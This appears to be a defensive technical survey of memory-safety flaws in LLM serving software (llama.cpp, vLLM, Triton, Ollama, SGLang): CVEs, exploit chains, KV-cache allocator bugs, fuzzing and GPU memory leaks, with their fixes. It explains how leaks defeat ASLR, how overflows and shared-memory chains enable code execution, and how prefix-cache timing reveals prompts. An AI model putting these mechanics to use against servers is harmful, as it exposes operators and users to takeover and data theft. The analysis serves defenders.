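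In llama.cpp's server, discarding 100 tokens moves the token at position 4,000 to 3,900, so discarding −100 would move it to 4,100, outside a list of 4,096. The flaw matters only on servers that discard tokens to shift the context when it fills up. OSV lists a score of 8.8, which assumes that another user has to do something first. That assumption is hard to explain, because the attacker sends the setting directly, and without it the score would be 9.8. llama.cpp's developers have since made the server replace negative values with 0, which makes the server choose how many tokens to discard. There are no known reports of attacks.

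### Supplied embeddings

A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. vLLM can let clients skip this step and send embeddings they computed themselves. The client saves the embeddings as a PyTorch tensor, encodes the file as text and puts that text in a completion request.

vLLM took some care with these files. It loaded them in the mode that refuses to call arbitrary functions, so an ordinary pickle attack would have failed, and it checked that the result was a tensor of floating-point numbers. The flaw, CVE-2025-62164, was in how it handled sparse tensors, as Corgea's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* explains.

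A sparse tensor stores only nonzero numbers and their positions. vLLM converted it to an ordinary tensor by reserving space for the full array and writing each number to its place. In an array of 10 rows and 4 columns, with places numbered from 0 to 39, a number listed for row 25 and column 0 would go to place 100, past the end of the reserved space. PyTorch can check for such positions, but the check has been off by default since version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't turn it on.

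The attacker can choose both where in memory to write and what value to write there. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists this as a "write-what-where" weakness. It is more precise than a plain overflow because the attacker can change one number without changing those next to it. According to the advisory, a crash is certain and code execution is possible.

GitLab's score of 8.8 is based on an attacker who has an account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the same route unauthenticated, which describes a default installation better, because vLLM has no login unless the operator sets one up.

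The flaw affects versions from 0.10.2, and the databases list 0.11.1 as the fix. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, however, that release only turned supplied embeddings off by default. The missing check was not added until version 0.13.0, so an operator who had turned the feature back on was still exposed. VulnCheck published this second record in June 2026, seven months after the first. Until then, someone running 0.12.0 with embeddings enabled could not have learned from the records that it was vulnerable. Neither record mentions attacks.

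### Video in vLLM

Pictures and videos are risky inputs for much the same reason as model files. A compressed video contains values for its dimensions, channels and block sizes, and the decoder, usually written in C for speed, uses these values to determine which memory to access. Model servers also tend to use third-party decoders. For example, vLLM passes videos to OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes a copy of FFmpeg, a widely used collection of decoders.

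CVE-2026-22778 combines a decoder flaw with a leak in vLLM's replies. A client sends a link to a video, and vLLM downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV. The decoder flaw is an overflow that occurs if the video consists of JPEG 2000 images. An operator who checked only vLLM's code would not have found this overflow, which has a separate identifier, CVE-2025-9951, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*.

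Video formats often store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and half the height, because people notice less detail in colour. The decoder keeps each in a buffer of matching size. A field in the file states which channel is which, and the decoder followed it without checking that the data would fit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) works through a frame of 150 by 64 pixels:

brightness data: 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes

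colour buffer: 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes

If the file labels the brightness data as colour, the decoder writes 7,200 bytes past the end of the buffer. The length of the overflow in bytes is always three quarters of the number of pixels, so whoever makes the video controls it.

The objects an overflow can reach include a record that stores the address of a function the program calls when it no longer needs a buffer. An attacker who overwrites this address can redirect the program. But ASLR randomizes memory addresses, so the attacker has to guess which one to write, and a wrong guess will most likely crash the server.

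The missing information came from an error message. When the image library PIL can't identify a picture, its error includes Python's standard description of the object holding the data, which contains the object's memory address. vLLM returned the whole message to the client. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduces the number of guesses from four billion to about eight. At one attempt per second, that cuts the time needed from more than a century to about eight seconds, though in practice a large model takes much longer than that to restart after each crash.

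The chain works only on servers that offer a video model. On a default installation, an attacker needs no account, and OSV warns that setting an API key doesn't help, because one route processes the video before checking the key. The flaw affects versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. Version 0.14.1 removed addresses from error messages and, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, uses a repaired release of OpenCV. OX Security suggests turning off video models where an upgrade isn't possible.

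MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* shows no known exploitation as of 3 February 2026, the day after publication. Orca Security found no publicly confirmed attacks, but noted that a detailed technical account was already available.

### The same leak through other routes

vLLM's developers only partly fixed the error message, because the software has several ways of answering a request. They added a function that deletes memory addresses from error text and called it in the code for OpenAI-style requests. Six days later they added routes for Anthropic-style requests, and these routes returned errors unfiltered. They added a token-counting route in March and a live speech-to-text connection in May, both with the same fault.

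vLLM did have a general error handler that filtered messages, but it acted only on errors that nothing else had caught. The new routes caught their own errors and wrote their own replies. The speech connection uses WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way messages, and these don't pass through the handler at all. Kai Aizen, who found the gaps, suggests filtering every outgoing error in one place, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026). That seems a better repair than adding the call to each route, since the developers had already forgotten it three times.

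OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) gives this second flaw a score of only 5.3. That is fair for the leak alone, because version 0.14.1 had already replaced the faulty decoder. But the leaked address would be just as useful to an attacker with the next write flaw found in vLLM or one of its libraries. The developers fixed the leak in 0.23.1rc0. Neither record lists any attacks.

### Images in llamafile

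llamafile packages a model and a copy of llama.cpp as a single program. Version 0.10.7, released in early December 2026, fixes a heap overflow that occurs when a user uploads a tall, narrow picture in its chat mode. Local Model Watch's *llamafile v0.10.7公開* (2026) places it in a function called `print_image()`. Judging by the name, this function displays the picture and does not decode it, so even a picture that the decoder handles correctly could cause the overflow.

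The flaw affects only chat mode with image input, and an attacker would presumably have to persuade someone to open a specially prepared picture. The release notes don't indicate whether the overflow is exploitable or include a CVE number. Without those details a severity rating would be guesswork, but people who open pictures from others in llamafile's chat should upgrade.

### Saved conversations in llama.cpp

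A long conversation takes time to process, so llama.cpp's server can save the conversation's KV cache to a file and load it later. The operator turns this on by choosing a folder with the `slot_save_path` option. Like a model file, the saved file contains counts and sizes that the server has to check when it restores the conversation.

CVE-2026-43629 is a missing check in that step. NVD's *CVE-2026-43629 Detail* describes a function that uses the number of cells in the file to calculate how much data to write, where a cell is the cache's entry for one position in the text. The multiplication can overflow, or its result can be larger than the buffer. In either case, the server writes data from the file past the end of the buffer. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* lists code execution and damage to the model's weights among the possible results. A server with damaged weights might keep responding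 to requests but give wrong answers.

An attacker needs permission to write to the folder, which an ordinary client doesn't have. A client can ask the server to save a conversation, but the server writes the file. Realistically, an attacker would need a folder that several users or programs share, or a second flaw that lets them place files on the machine. The severity scores therefore look high for most installations. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) gives 9.2 under CVSS 4.0, and Averlon gives 8.1 under version 3.1.

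A companion flaw, CVE-2026-43630, can reveal the memory addresses an attacker would need to exploit the write. A saved file with an oversized sequence number makes the server read past the end of an array and log what it finds, including memory addresses. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630*, the attacker must place the file before someone restores it. To get the addresses, the attacker must also be able to read the log.

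OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) lists b8487 as the first build without the read flaw. The record for the write flaw covers builds b4882 to b9058 but names no fixed build, so b9058 may only be the last build tested. Cyera, whose DEF CON 34 study found both flaws, checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026 and found that five of the ten llama.cpp flaws it had found were still unpatched. Operators should assume that the write flaw may still be open, and either leave `slot_save_path` unset or allow only the server to write to that folder. The records mention no attacks using either flaw.

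### Shared memory in NVIDIA Triton

Sending a large tensor over a network connection means copying it several times. Two programs on the same machine can avoid this with shared memory, a block of memory that the operating system makes available to both under a name. In NVIDIA Triton's shared-memory interface, a client creates a block, registers its name with the server, and then sends requests for Triton to read the input from that block and write the output there.

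Triton also uses shared memory internally. Its Python backend has a C++ component and a separate process that runs the model, and the two exchange messages through their own shared memory block. The block's name contains a long random identifier, so an outsider can't realistically guess it. The operating system lets Triton access the block because Triton owns it.

In Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz combined the two uses:

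1. A very large request made the Python backend run out of shared memory. The error message sent back to the client included the full name of the internal block.
2. The client registered that name as if the block were its own. Triton didn't check whether a name belonged to a client or to the server.
3. The client could then read and change the backend's private data with ordinary inference requests.

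The block holds tensors, pointers, and a queue of internal messages. Changing a pointer can make the backend access memory far outside the block, and a forged message can make it process data it would never have produced. Wiz describes both as ways to run code but has not published the details.

NVIDIA assigned three CVE numbers. Security Affairs' *Chaining NVIDIA’s Triton Server flaws exposes AI systems to remote takeover* reproduces its descriptions and scores.

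| CVE | What a request can do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | Exceed the shared memory limit and reveal information | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | Cause an out-of-bounds read | 5.9 |
| CVE-2025-23319 | Cause an out-of-bounds write | 8.1 |

None of the three flaws is rated critical on its own, but together they may let a stranger take over the server. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so the scores don't reflect the effect of combining them.

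The vLLM leak revealed an address that made an existing overflow more likely to succeed, but an attacker could have crashed the server without it. In Triton, the attacker needed the leaked name to reach the internal block at all. Even after the leak, Triton could have stopped the attack by refusing to register its own blocks, which would have been more dependable than keeping the name secret.

The evidence for a complete takeover is good but not conclusive. Wiz tried to demonstrate a Triton exploit at Pwn2Own Berlin on 15 May 2025, the day it reported the chain to NVIDIA, but ran out of time. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) also records two successful attacks on Triton by other teams, both using bugs that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched. The contest organiser's advisory, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (Zero Day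 Initiative, 2025), describes an out-of-bounds write through the backend's internal messages that needs no login. Combined with other flaws, the write lets an attacker run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. It appears to be the last step of Wiz's chain.

An attack requires the Python backend and access to the shared-memory interface. Several other backends use the Python backend internally, so servers without Python models can also be vulnerable. NVIDIA released fixes in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025. Wiz advises upgrading both the server and the backend, and mentions no attacks.

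NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September describes another flaw, still present after the August release, that lets an attacker find and access the Python backend's shared memory. This time the stated result is a crash. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists the flaw as CVE-2025-23329, with a score of 7.5, and says it was fixed in version 25.08. Presumably attackers had a second way to learn the name or get past the new check.

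### HTTP requests in many pieces

Version 25.07 also fixed two flaws in the code that receives requests, which runs before Triton reads any tensor. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes these flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311. Both involve the stack, the region of memory where running functions keep temporary data. The stack is much smaller than the heap, often 8 megabytes on Linux, and a program that exceeds it usually crashes.

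Triton's HTTP code stores an incoming request in segments. To process the request, it made a list of them on the stack, using 16 bytes per segment. An ordinary request has one segment, so the list is tiny. But the HTTP standard lets a client send a request in any number of chunks without announcing the total length, and very small chunks can lead to a very large number of segments.

The server did not limit the size of the list, and each 6-byte chunk the attacker sent took up 16 bytes of stack. About 3 megabytes of chunks would therefore fill an 8-megabyte stack, which matches the size of the request Trail of Bits needed to crash a server with default settings.

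The same code handled inference, model loading, logging settings and several other functions. Blocking the administrative routes would not have been enough, because a server has to leave inference open to its clients. Most of these routes require no login by default. A proxy in front of the server might have helped if it limited or reassembled chunked requests.

Both flaws are scored 9.8 on the assumption that an attacker can run code. Trail of Bits tried to run code using an automated series of crashes but did not succeed. The company still considers code execution realistic and cites Wiz's work, which is weak support because Wiz exploited a different mechanism in a different part of Triton. A score based on the crash alone would be 7.5.

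NVIDIA's own record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23311* (2025), lists all versions before 25.07 as affected. The fix puts the list on the heap and returns an error if there isn't enough memory. CISA had no evidence of exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 6 August 2025, according to GCVE (2025). NVIDIA's August *Security Bulletin* (2025) also describes three simpler flaws that let an invalid request crash the server by causing an excessive memory reservation or an integer overflow.

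Upgrading Triton to version 25.07 is no longer enough. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) reports newer vulnerabilities in versions before 26.05. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists 26.06 as the patched version, so operators should install that version or later.

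## Errors in the GPU memory shared between users

A model server with many users keeps all their KV caches in the same GPU memory. vLLM and SGLang divide up this memory themselves, and a bookkeeping mistake can make one user's request read or overwrite another user's data. Ordinary traffic can trigger such a mistake, without a malformed file or request.

### How PagedAttention divides the memory

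For every token it processes, a model stores two lists of numbers, the key and value vectors, which it reads again for each later token. The cache therefore grows as the answer does, and the server can't know in advance how long the answer will be. PagedAttention, the method that vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM use, hands out memory in small pieces as requests need it. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGUARD*, describe how it works:

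1. At startup, the server reserves one large buffer on the GPU and cuts it into blocks of equal size.
2. A list called the block pool records how many holders each block has. A block with none is free.
3. When a request arrives, the server splits its text into block-sized pieces and assigns a block to each piece.
4. The server writes these assignments into a block table, which has one row per request.
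5. Before each round of computation, it copies the rows it needs to GPU memory.
6. The GPU kernels look up a block number in this copy, calculate the block's address and read the stored vectors. They use the same lookup to store the vectors of new tokens.

In vLLM a block holds 16 tokens and takes up about 64 KiB, according to PyTorch.

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions to the model. The vectors for that text are the same each time, so the server can keep the blocks that store them after a request ends and let later requests read them. This is called prefix caching. Shared blocks must be read-only, because a write by one request would change the input of every other request using that block.

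PagedAttention is a memory allocator, much like the one that manages a C program's heap. It hands out blocks of memory, tracks which requests are using them, and takes them back. It can have the same kinds of bugs, such as freeing a block that is still in use.

### A block freed too early

Suppose the buffer has four blocks, numbered 0 to 3, and each holds two words. Request A is "Translate this: good morning". Its first two words go into block 0 and the other two into block 1. The prefix cache also holds block 0, because other requests may begin with "Translate this".

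When A finishes, the server should remove A's hold on both blocks. Block 1 becomes free, but the prefix cache still holds block 0. If the server mistakenly frees block 0 too, the next request can receive it. Request B, "My diagnosis", needs one block.

| Event | Holders of blocks 0 to 3, correct | Holders of blocks 0 to 3, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| A is running | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| A finishes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
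| B starts | 1, 1, 0, 0 (B gets block 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (B gets block 0) |

B now overwrites block 0 with the vectors for "My diagnosis", while the prefix cache still lists the block under "Translate this". The next person to send a request that starts with "Translate this" gets an answer based partly on B's text. This is a use-after-free, with a block number in place of a pointer. The example is based on a flaw in SGLang that its developers have since fixed.

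The final row of counts in the buggy case, 1, 0, 0, 0, matches the counts on a server without the bug after A finished, so checking only the counts at that point would not reveal the error.

### Why ordinary sanitizers find nothing

A sanitizer adds checks to a program under test and reports memory errors when they happen. Most sanitizers check addresses. If each of the four blocks takes up 64 KiB, the buffer is 262,144 bytes long and

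address = start of buffer + block number × 65,536

Any block number from 0 to 3 gives an address inside the buffer, so the mistaken write to block 0 passes. Only a number outside that range would cause an alarm.

NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer has this limitation because the server requested the buffer from the GPU as a single allocation. The tool can also check for reads of uninitialized memory, but after a request writes to a block, the tool treats that block as initialized from then on, even if the server reassigns it to another user.

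Developers could register every block separately with Compute Sanitizer. Cheong and colleagues tried this on vLLM and found that a small model took 522 times as long per token, even at one request per second. CPU sanitizers often put unused guard areas around each object and delay the reuse of freed memory. On a GPU, both would take space from the cache, so the server could handle fewer users.

### The 29 past bugs

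Cheong and colleagues collected 29 bugs of this kind from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang, and reproduced each one.

| Type | What goes wrong | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized read | A request reads part of a block that nobody has filled for it | 1 | 7 |
| Wrong mapping | The table sends a request to the wrong block | 1 | 5 |
| Use-after-free | The server frees a block that something still uses | 1 | 4 |
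| Out-of-bounds access | A request uses table entries or memory beyond its own | 2 | 1 |
| Permission violation | A request writes to a shared block or to someone else's | 2 | 1 |
| Stale mapping | The table keeps an old block number after a change | 0 | 2 |
| Double free | The server frees the same block twice | 0 | 1 |
| Stale mapping and uninitialized read | Both in one bug | 0 | 1 |

SGLang's total may be larger because it has more of these bugs or because its developers have found and documented more of them, so the total doesn't necessarily mean that its code is worse.

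Many of the bugs come from features that save time or memory. In one vLLM bug, the server moved older cache blocks from the GPU to ordinary memory. When it later had to load two of them back, it loaded only one but marked both as complete, so the request read whatever the other block contained. Another vLLM bug came from padding, the empty rows that fill a batch of requests up to a fixed size. The padding rows kept old block numbers, so the server wrote meaningless data into blocks that belonged to active requests. When researchers reproduced this bug, 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the corrected version.

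Most of the 29 bugs had no visible effect when Cheong and colleagues replayed them, so user complaints would be a poor way to find them. All 29 have fixes. The researchers list pull requests but no CVE numbers, and mention no attacks.

### KVGuard's records and checks

KVGuard, which Cheong and colleagues built and published in November 2026, keeps a small shadow record for each block. The record lists which requests may use the block and whether each may write to it or only read it. It also marks which entries have been written since the server last allocated the block. vLLM and SGLang never reuse a request's number, so if an old request tries to use a block that now belongs to another request, the old request's number is no longer on the list.

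KVGuard compares the server's actions with these records at five points:

1. When the server allocates, shares or frees a block, the block must be in the right state. For example, a block that it allocates must have no holder.
2. In the block table, every block in a request's row must be one that the request may use.
3. The copy of the table in GPU memory must match the original.
4. When a kernel looks up a block number, it must use the current request's row and stay within the valid entries.
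5. When a kernel accesses a block, the request must have permission, and it may read only entries that hold current data.

In the example with four blocks, the first check stops the server when it tries to give block 0 to request B, because the shadow record still shows a holder. The developer learns about the mistake before anyone receives a wrong answer. Checking allocations alone would not be enough, because 23 of the 37 old and new bugs that the researchers list show up only at the last three checks.

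KVGuard detected all 29 past bugs and reported nothing on the fixed versions. The researchers designed the tool with these bugs in mind, so the eight new problems it found, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, are better evidence that it works.

The new problems vary in seriousness. In one, SGLang frees the cache of a cancelled request while another machine is still copying it. In another, several answers to the same prompt share one transfer number, so their data ends up in each other's blocks. Two have no visible effect now because the kernels ignore the bad entries, but a later change to a kernel could expose them. Another, in which a request waits forever although enough blocks are free, is hardly a memory error. Cheong and colleagues report no attacks. They submitted a fix for each problem but don't report whether the maintainers accepted the fixes, so some problems may still be open.

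### What the checks cost

KVGuard added the least delay with Qwen 2.5 14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, increasing the average time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. With Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, each token took about 1.8 to 3.7 times as long on ordinary chat prompts, and up to 10.8 times as long on prompts of several thousand tokens.

The difference arises because KVGuard does the same amount of work at every step, whatever the size of the model. A step takes less than 2 milliseconds with the smallest model, so the extra work can double it. With the larger models, a step takes 6 to 17 milliseconds, and the same work adds little. The shadow records use at most 0.11% as much memory as the cache.

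At four requests per second on vLLM, Compute Sanitizer made the smallest model take about 116 times as long per token, compared with 2.1 times for KVGuard. It still treated the whole cache as a single allocation.

Cheong and colleagues present KVGuard as a development tool. They suggest running it in automated tests, before releases and when investigating corrupted answers. A large operator could also run it on a small share of its machines. KVGuard won't directly protect users of most servers, but those users benefit if developers find more bugs before release.

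KVGuard also doesn't cover hash collisions in prefix caching or errors in the scales that accompany a quantized cache. Prefix caching uses a hash, a kind of fingerprint, to recognise text the server has already processed. If two different texts have the same hash (a collision), the server shares the wrong block even though every permission is correct.

### GRIEF: fuzzing with overlapping requests

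KVGuard can detect an error only if something triggers it. One way to trigger errors is fuzzing, which tests a program with very many automatically generated inputs. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presents a fuzzer called GRIEF. It changes the timing and combination of many valid requests, rather than the bytes of a single input as ordinary fuzzers do, because errors in shared memory often depend on which requests overlap.

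Each GRIEF test is a schedule of when clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect. GRIEF shifts these times, adds and removes events, and joins parts of different schedules. It favours schedules that strain the server, for instance by filling the cache. It simulates an attacker who is an ordinary client with no special access and can't choose a particular victim.

A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer is not, because a model can legitimately answer the same prompt in different ways. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule and finds the first token where the two answers differ. It then calculates

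gap = log-probability of the new token − log-probability of the original token

using the probabilities from the replay. If the gap is small and the original token is still among the most likely ones, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless. For example, probabilities of 41% and 40% give a gap of about 0.02, which rounding could explain. Probabilities of 90% and 1% give a gap of 4.5, which suggests that something in the server changed the calculation.

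The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a very small model so that they could run many tests. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed by the developers, and two CVE numbers. However, their summary table lists only 13:

| Class | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
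| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The confirmed findings do add up to 10, so the two that are missing must be unconfirmed.

Only the first class clearly concerns memory safety, but the slowdowns can be serious. In one test, a single client repeated a valid request to vLLM for 47 minutes, during which only 16 requests from other users received a first token. In a normal period before the test, 3,618 requests had completed. Zhao and colleagues withhold the details of the request and don't report a fix.

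They also crashed SGLang with a mix of requests for different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. The server's list of active adapters no longer matched the ones it had loaded, and a failed assertion stopped the program. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw in version 0.5.10.post1, with a severity score of only 2.9. A proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance in July 2026, so it is safest to assume the flaw is unpatched. The record mentions a public exploit but no attacks.

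### The disputed contamination result

GRIEF's most alarming finding is that one request can change the answer to another. Zhao and colleagues tested this on vLLM with school mathematics problems, whose correct answers are known. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the suspected flaw.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. With the trigger request, it answered 63 every time because it left out the first 24. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error. Another example is less convincing, because the model worked out the correct answer, 20, but then repeated its calculation until it reached the length limit. The program that marked the answers took the last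 number in the text, which was 40.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't support their remark that a wrong value was "copied from another request". When they replaced the text of the trigger request with two quite different texts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. If the model had been reading the other request's data, a different text should normally have changed the answer. The value, 63, is also easy to explain from the problem itself, as 48 + 15. They accept that the effect doesn't look like direct leakage of text.

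In the original vulnerability report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, Zyz3366 (2026) blames vLLM for reusing cache blocks without zeroing them and warns that one user's conversation could appear "verbatim" in another's answer. But reusing an uncleared block is harmless as long as each request reads only the entries it has written. The report doesn't include an example of leaked text.

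The flaw numbered CVE-2026-7141 in April 2026 may not involve a memory error. NVD's entry for it recommended a patch at the time.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) has been marked as disputed since 25 August, with a note that the patch did not fix the problem. Anyone who relied on the April version of the record would have installed that patch.

The note also offers a harmless explanation. vLLM processes requests in batches, and batch size can determine which kernel runs and in what order it adds numbers. The computer rounds each intermediate result, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that answers from vLLM and SGLang can vary even when the model always picks the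 most likely token.

Rounding looks more likely than leftover data to be the cause, though there is some evidence for both. GRIEF's probability test should filter out near-ties, and the answers stayed correct when a normal request ran alongside, which both count against rounding. But the trigger request may have produced a different batch size from the normal one, and the researchers don't give the probability gap for these answers. The patch failed and the trigger's text made no difference, which both count against leftover data. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of the batch, and repeating the experiment with it turned on would largely settle the question.

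In late October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed and gave it a score of 2.9. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) listed a public exploit but no attacks. There is no confirmed fix.

### Corrupted answers and disclosed text

Cheong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both demonstrated wrong answers and, in KVGuard's case, accesses to other requests' blocks, but neither group recovered another user's words from the KV cache. Disclosure is still a reasonable worry because, in the example with four blocks, the model receives vectors computed from B's text, and its answer might reveal some of that text. However, an attacker would need the right block at the right moment, and a model that receives vectors out of context may produce nonsense.

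A better-established way to learn about other users' prompts is to time the server's responses, which requires no memory error. A server answers sooner when the opening of a prompt is already in the prefix cache, so an attacker can guess an opening and measure the delay. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570* describes this flaw in vLLM versions before 0.9.0 and mentions no attacks. vLLM's *Prefix Caching* explains that a request can now include a salt, an extra value in the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. A salt wouldn't prevent the use-after-free in the example, because B received block 0 through a mistaken free, not a hash match.

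### LeftoverLocals

In an earlier case, researchers recovered other users' answers from GPU memory outside the KV cache. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, which Tyler Sorensen discovered in 2023. It affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination.

A GPU has small areas of fast local memory next to its processing cores, where kernels copy data while they work on it. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between kernels, so one program could read what another had left there. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, which an ordinary client of a model server can't do.

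Local memory is too small to hold a whole model, but the attack didn't need one. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers could read about 5.5 MB at a time, or about 181 MB over the 33 layers of a model with 7 billion weights. They used this data in two steps:

1. They compared the leaked weights with public models to identify the one the victim was using, and downloaded a full copy.
2. They waited for the last layer, whose input is small enough to fit into local memory, and read all of it.

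In this model, the input to the last layer has 4,096 numbers, and the layer's weights form a table of 32,001 by 4,096 (Sorensen, 2024, *LeftoverLocals*). Multiplying the two gives a score for each of 32,001 possible tokens, and the scores determine which token comes next. The researchers could follow the answer as the model produced it by repeating this for each token. Some words were missing, repeated or wrong, but the text was easy to understand.

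For the demonstration, the researchers made one change to llama.cpp, replacing its routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector with a more typical one that keeps the whole input in local memory. Trail of Bits believes the attack would also work without this change but would need more complicated mathematics.

| Manufacturer | Response |
|---|---|
| AMD | Optional protection from May 2024, off by default |
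| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Fixed in driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Reported that their GPUs were not affected |
| Intel | No leak found in the device tested |

AMD's protection stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between them. AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* warns that this can reduce performance. Installing a new driver is not enough, because an administrator also has to turn the protection on. As of the bulletin's last revision, in July 2025, AMD planned to release the Windows drivers for several older product lines that October.

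Customers of large cloud services faced less risk. Sorensen noted in 2024 that Amazon and Microsoft did not let different customers share a GPU, and that high-end AMD and NVIDIA GPUs can be physically partitioned. Trail of Bits mentions no real attacks, but GPUs don't log reads of leftover memory, so a victim would have been unlikely to notice one.

Clearing memory between programs also does not separate the users of a single vLLM or SGLang server, because their requests all run inside the same program and the GPU cannot distinguish one user's memory blocks from another's.

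## What sensitive data a model server's memory holds

A model server's ordinary memory holds the text of prompts, along with passwords and keys unrelated to the model. GPU memory holds prompts mostly as numbers computed from that text.

### How the data gets into memory

A model server holds users' prompts in memory. Chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so a single request may contain hours of earlier questions and replies. The server puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, before the conversation. The system prompt can also contain private details. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support service that inserts the customer's name and account number. The server also holds the model's reply in memory as the model produces it.

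Coding agents, which let a model open files and run commands, add more sensitive data to the server's memory. The agent does this work on a developer's machine and sends the results to the model in its next request. Cyera points out that engineers often connect tools such as Claude Code to Ollama, which puts the tools' output on the server's heap. An agent that opens a configuration file may therefore send the server a password that the developer would never type into a prompt.

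Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Ollama reads its configuration from them, including the network address it listens on. On Linux, operators often set them in the file that defines the background service, according to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026). A program receives every variable in its environment, even those it never uses, so when someone starts Ollama from a terminal, it also receives any API keys that the terminal session holds for other programs. Access tokens for model registries often reach the server the same way.

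### What researchers recovered through the Ollama flaw

CVE-2026-7482, the flaw that made Ollama copy stray memory into a model file and upload it, is the best evidence of what a remote attacker can get from a model server's memory. Cyera's test recovered three kinds of data. The advisories list several more, and a blog post on trackr.live also lists registry credentials.

| Data | Evidence |
|---|---|
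| Other users' prompts | Recovered in Cyera's test |
| System prompts of other models | Recovered in Cyera's test |
| Environment variables | Recovered in Cyera's test |
| API keys | Possible, according to OSV and Red Hat |
| Conversation history | Possible, according to OSV and Cyera |
| Registry credentials | Possible, according to trackr.live |
| Source code, customer contracts, output of agents' tools | Possible, according to Cyera |

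Most of the "possible" entries are plausible because they follow from the recovered ones. API keys leak with environment variables if the operator stores them there, though Cyera doesn't report whether any variable in its test held a real key. Source code and contracts reach the server in prompts. But Cyera's test, in which three people chatted with one model, is too limited to support its statement that an attacker "can learn basically anything about the organization."

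Upgrading to version 0.17.1 does not protect keys that have already leaked. Cyera therefore advises anyone whose vulnerable server was reachable from the internet to replace all keys and tokens that were in its memory.

### Copies of prompts that outlast the reply

An attacker can steal data from a victim's request after it has finished. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how long prompts stay in the memory of llama.cpp's server. They put a random marker in each prompt, checked beforehand that it was not already in memory, and searched a snapshot of the server's memory for it after the reply. Each marker has 122 random bits, so a chance match is practically impossible.

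Each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies. The researchers took nine such measurements over three runs, and eight of them gave 13.

The copies also stayed in memory after the server handled other users' requests. In a second test, twelve users took turns on one server, and a single snapshot taken at the end still contained prompts from 11 of them, in 110 copies. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users exposed is wide, from about 65% to 99%.

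Ibrahim and colleagues put the recovered text at about 10.8 MB, but much of that is probably not prompt text. According to their appendix, the byte count covers the memory regions in which they found a match. Averaged over 110 copies, it comes to about 98 KB each, or roughly 16,000 English words, which is far longer than a test prompt is likely to be. The numbers of users and copies are more informative.

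The researchers inspected the server's memory directly rather than through a remote flaw. They assume the attacker is another program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension or an editor plug-in. Ubuntu, the system they used, by default stops ordinary programs from reading the memory of programs they did not start, which would hinder even that attacker. A remote attacker with an out-of-bounds read would see only the memory that the read reaches.

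The counts also can't be applied to the Ollama flaw, which exposes the memory of Ollama's main server. That server is written in Go and manages memory differently from llama.cpp's C++ server. Still, the experiment makes it more believable that a read at a random moment would find somebody's prompt.

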